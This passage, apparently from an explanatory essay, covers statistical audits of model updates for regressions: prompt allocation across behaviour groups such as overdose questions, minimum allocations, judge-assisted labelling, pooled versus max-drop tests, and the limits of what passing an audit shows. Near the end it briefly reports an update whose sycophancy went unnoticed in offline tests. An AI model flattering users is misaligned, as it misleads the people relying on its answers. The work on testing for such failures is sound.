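Under the average-case plan, the overdose group gets 25 prompts. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. That upper limit would be 1.0% with 300 prompts, 0.5% with 600 and 0.4% with 750.

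Severity weights alone don't ensure that a dangerous group gets enough prompts. The weights are a matter of judgement, and raising the overdose group's weight from 30 to 60 would increase its allocation from 600 prompts to 1,000. The plan also depends on $\sigma_j$, which the developer has to guess, and the guess is least reliable for rare behaviours. If the developer assumes that overdose answers never break, $\sigma_j$ is zero and the group gets no prompts, however severe a failure would be. Rare, high-stakes groups therefore need a minimum allocation that doesn't depend on the guess.

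Zhou and colleagues found a related problem when a language model judge predicts which answers have changed and people label a sample to check it. Neyman allocation rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident, even though a confident mistake can be large. In their tests, it therefore took more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. Their design gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection, in proportion to how much worse the outcome could be than predicted. This design needed fewer labels in total than every alternative they tried. It doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a developer would have to add that.

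The developer can also set a lower limit on the failure rate for groups where failures are more severe. Showing that the overdose group's failure rate is below 0.1%, instead of 1%, takes 2,995 overdose prompts without a failure, which is almost the whole budget. A random sample of real use would contain few such prompts, so the developer would have to collect or write them.

The developer should also weight the results. If 10% of the overdose answers break under the worst-case plan and nothing else does, 2.5% of the audit prompts fail, but only 0.1% of users' questions would. The developer should report each group's failure rate alongside any average.

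The choice of statistical test also depends on the aim. Kübler and colleagues' pooled test combines the flips from all groups and suits widespread damage. Their max-drop test uses the group with the strongest evidence of loss and corrects for having searched across groups. When they stored the weights of Llama-3.1 8B with 8 bits each, the max-drop test detected a significant loss ($p = 0.014$) but the pooled test did not ($p = 0.21$). They tested many model variants, so a single result of this size could be chance.

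### What a pass establishes

Passing the audit puts a limit on the failure rate for the groups the developer sampled, under the test's conditions, including the system prompt, language, conversation length and grading method. The result also depends on the choice of questions. In the main ReFrain comparison, ordinary training to decline lost 2.5% of the answerable questions, but it lost only 0.4% in the final check on new images.

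The 95% means that the testing procedure passes an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time, not that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being acceptable. For example, if 90 of 100 updated models are unacceptable and 5% of those pass, along with half of the 10 acceptable ones, nearly half of the released models would be unacceptable.

Acceptable losses can also add up. Ten updates that each break up to 1% of the previous model's correct answers could together break almost 10% of the original model's. Comparing each update with the same early version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the accumulated loss.

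Passing a test sets no limit on the damage to groups that nobody sampled. OpenAI's sycophantic update looked good in offline tests that did not cover sycophancy. Testing groups with no anchors gives some evidence about unlisted behaviours, but the number of groups then matters more than the number of prompts. If a developer drew twenty such groups at random and found no damage in any of them, up to 14% of all groups could still be damaged, at 95% confidence. With only two groups, as in the division of 10,000 prompts above, the limit is 78%. These limits assume that the groups are drawn from a complete list of behaviours, which no developer has.
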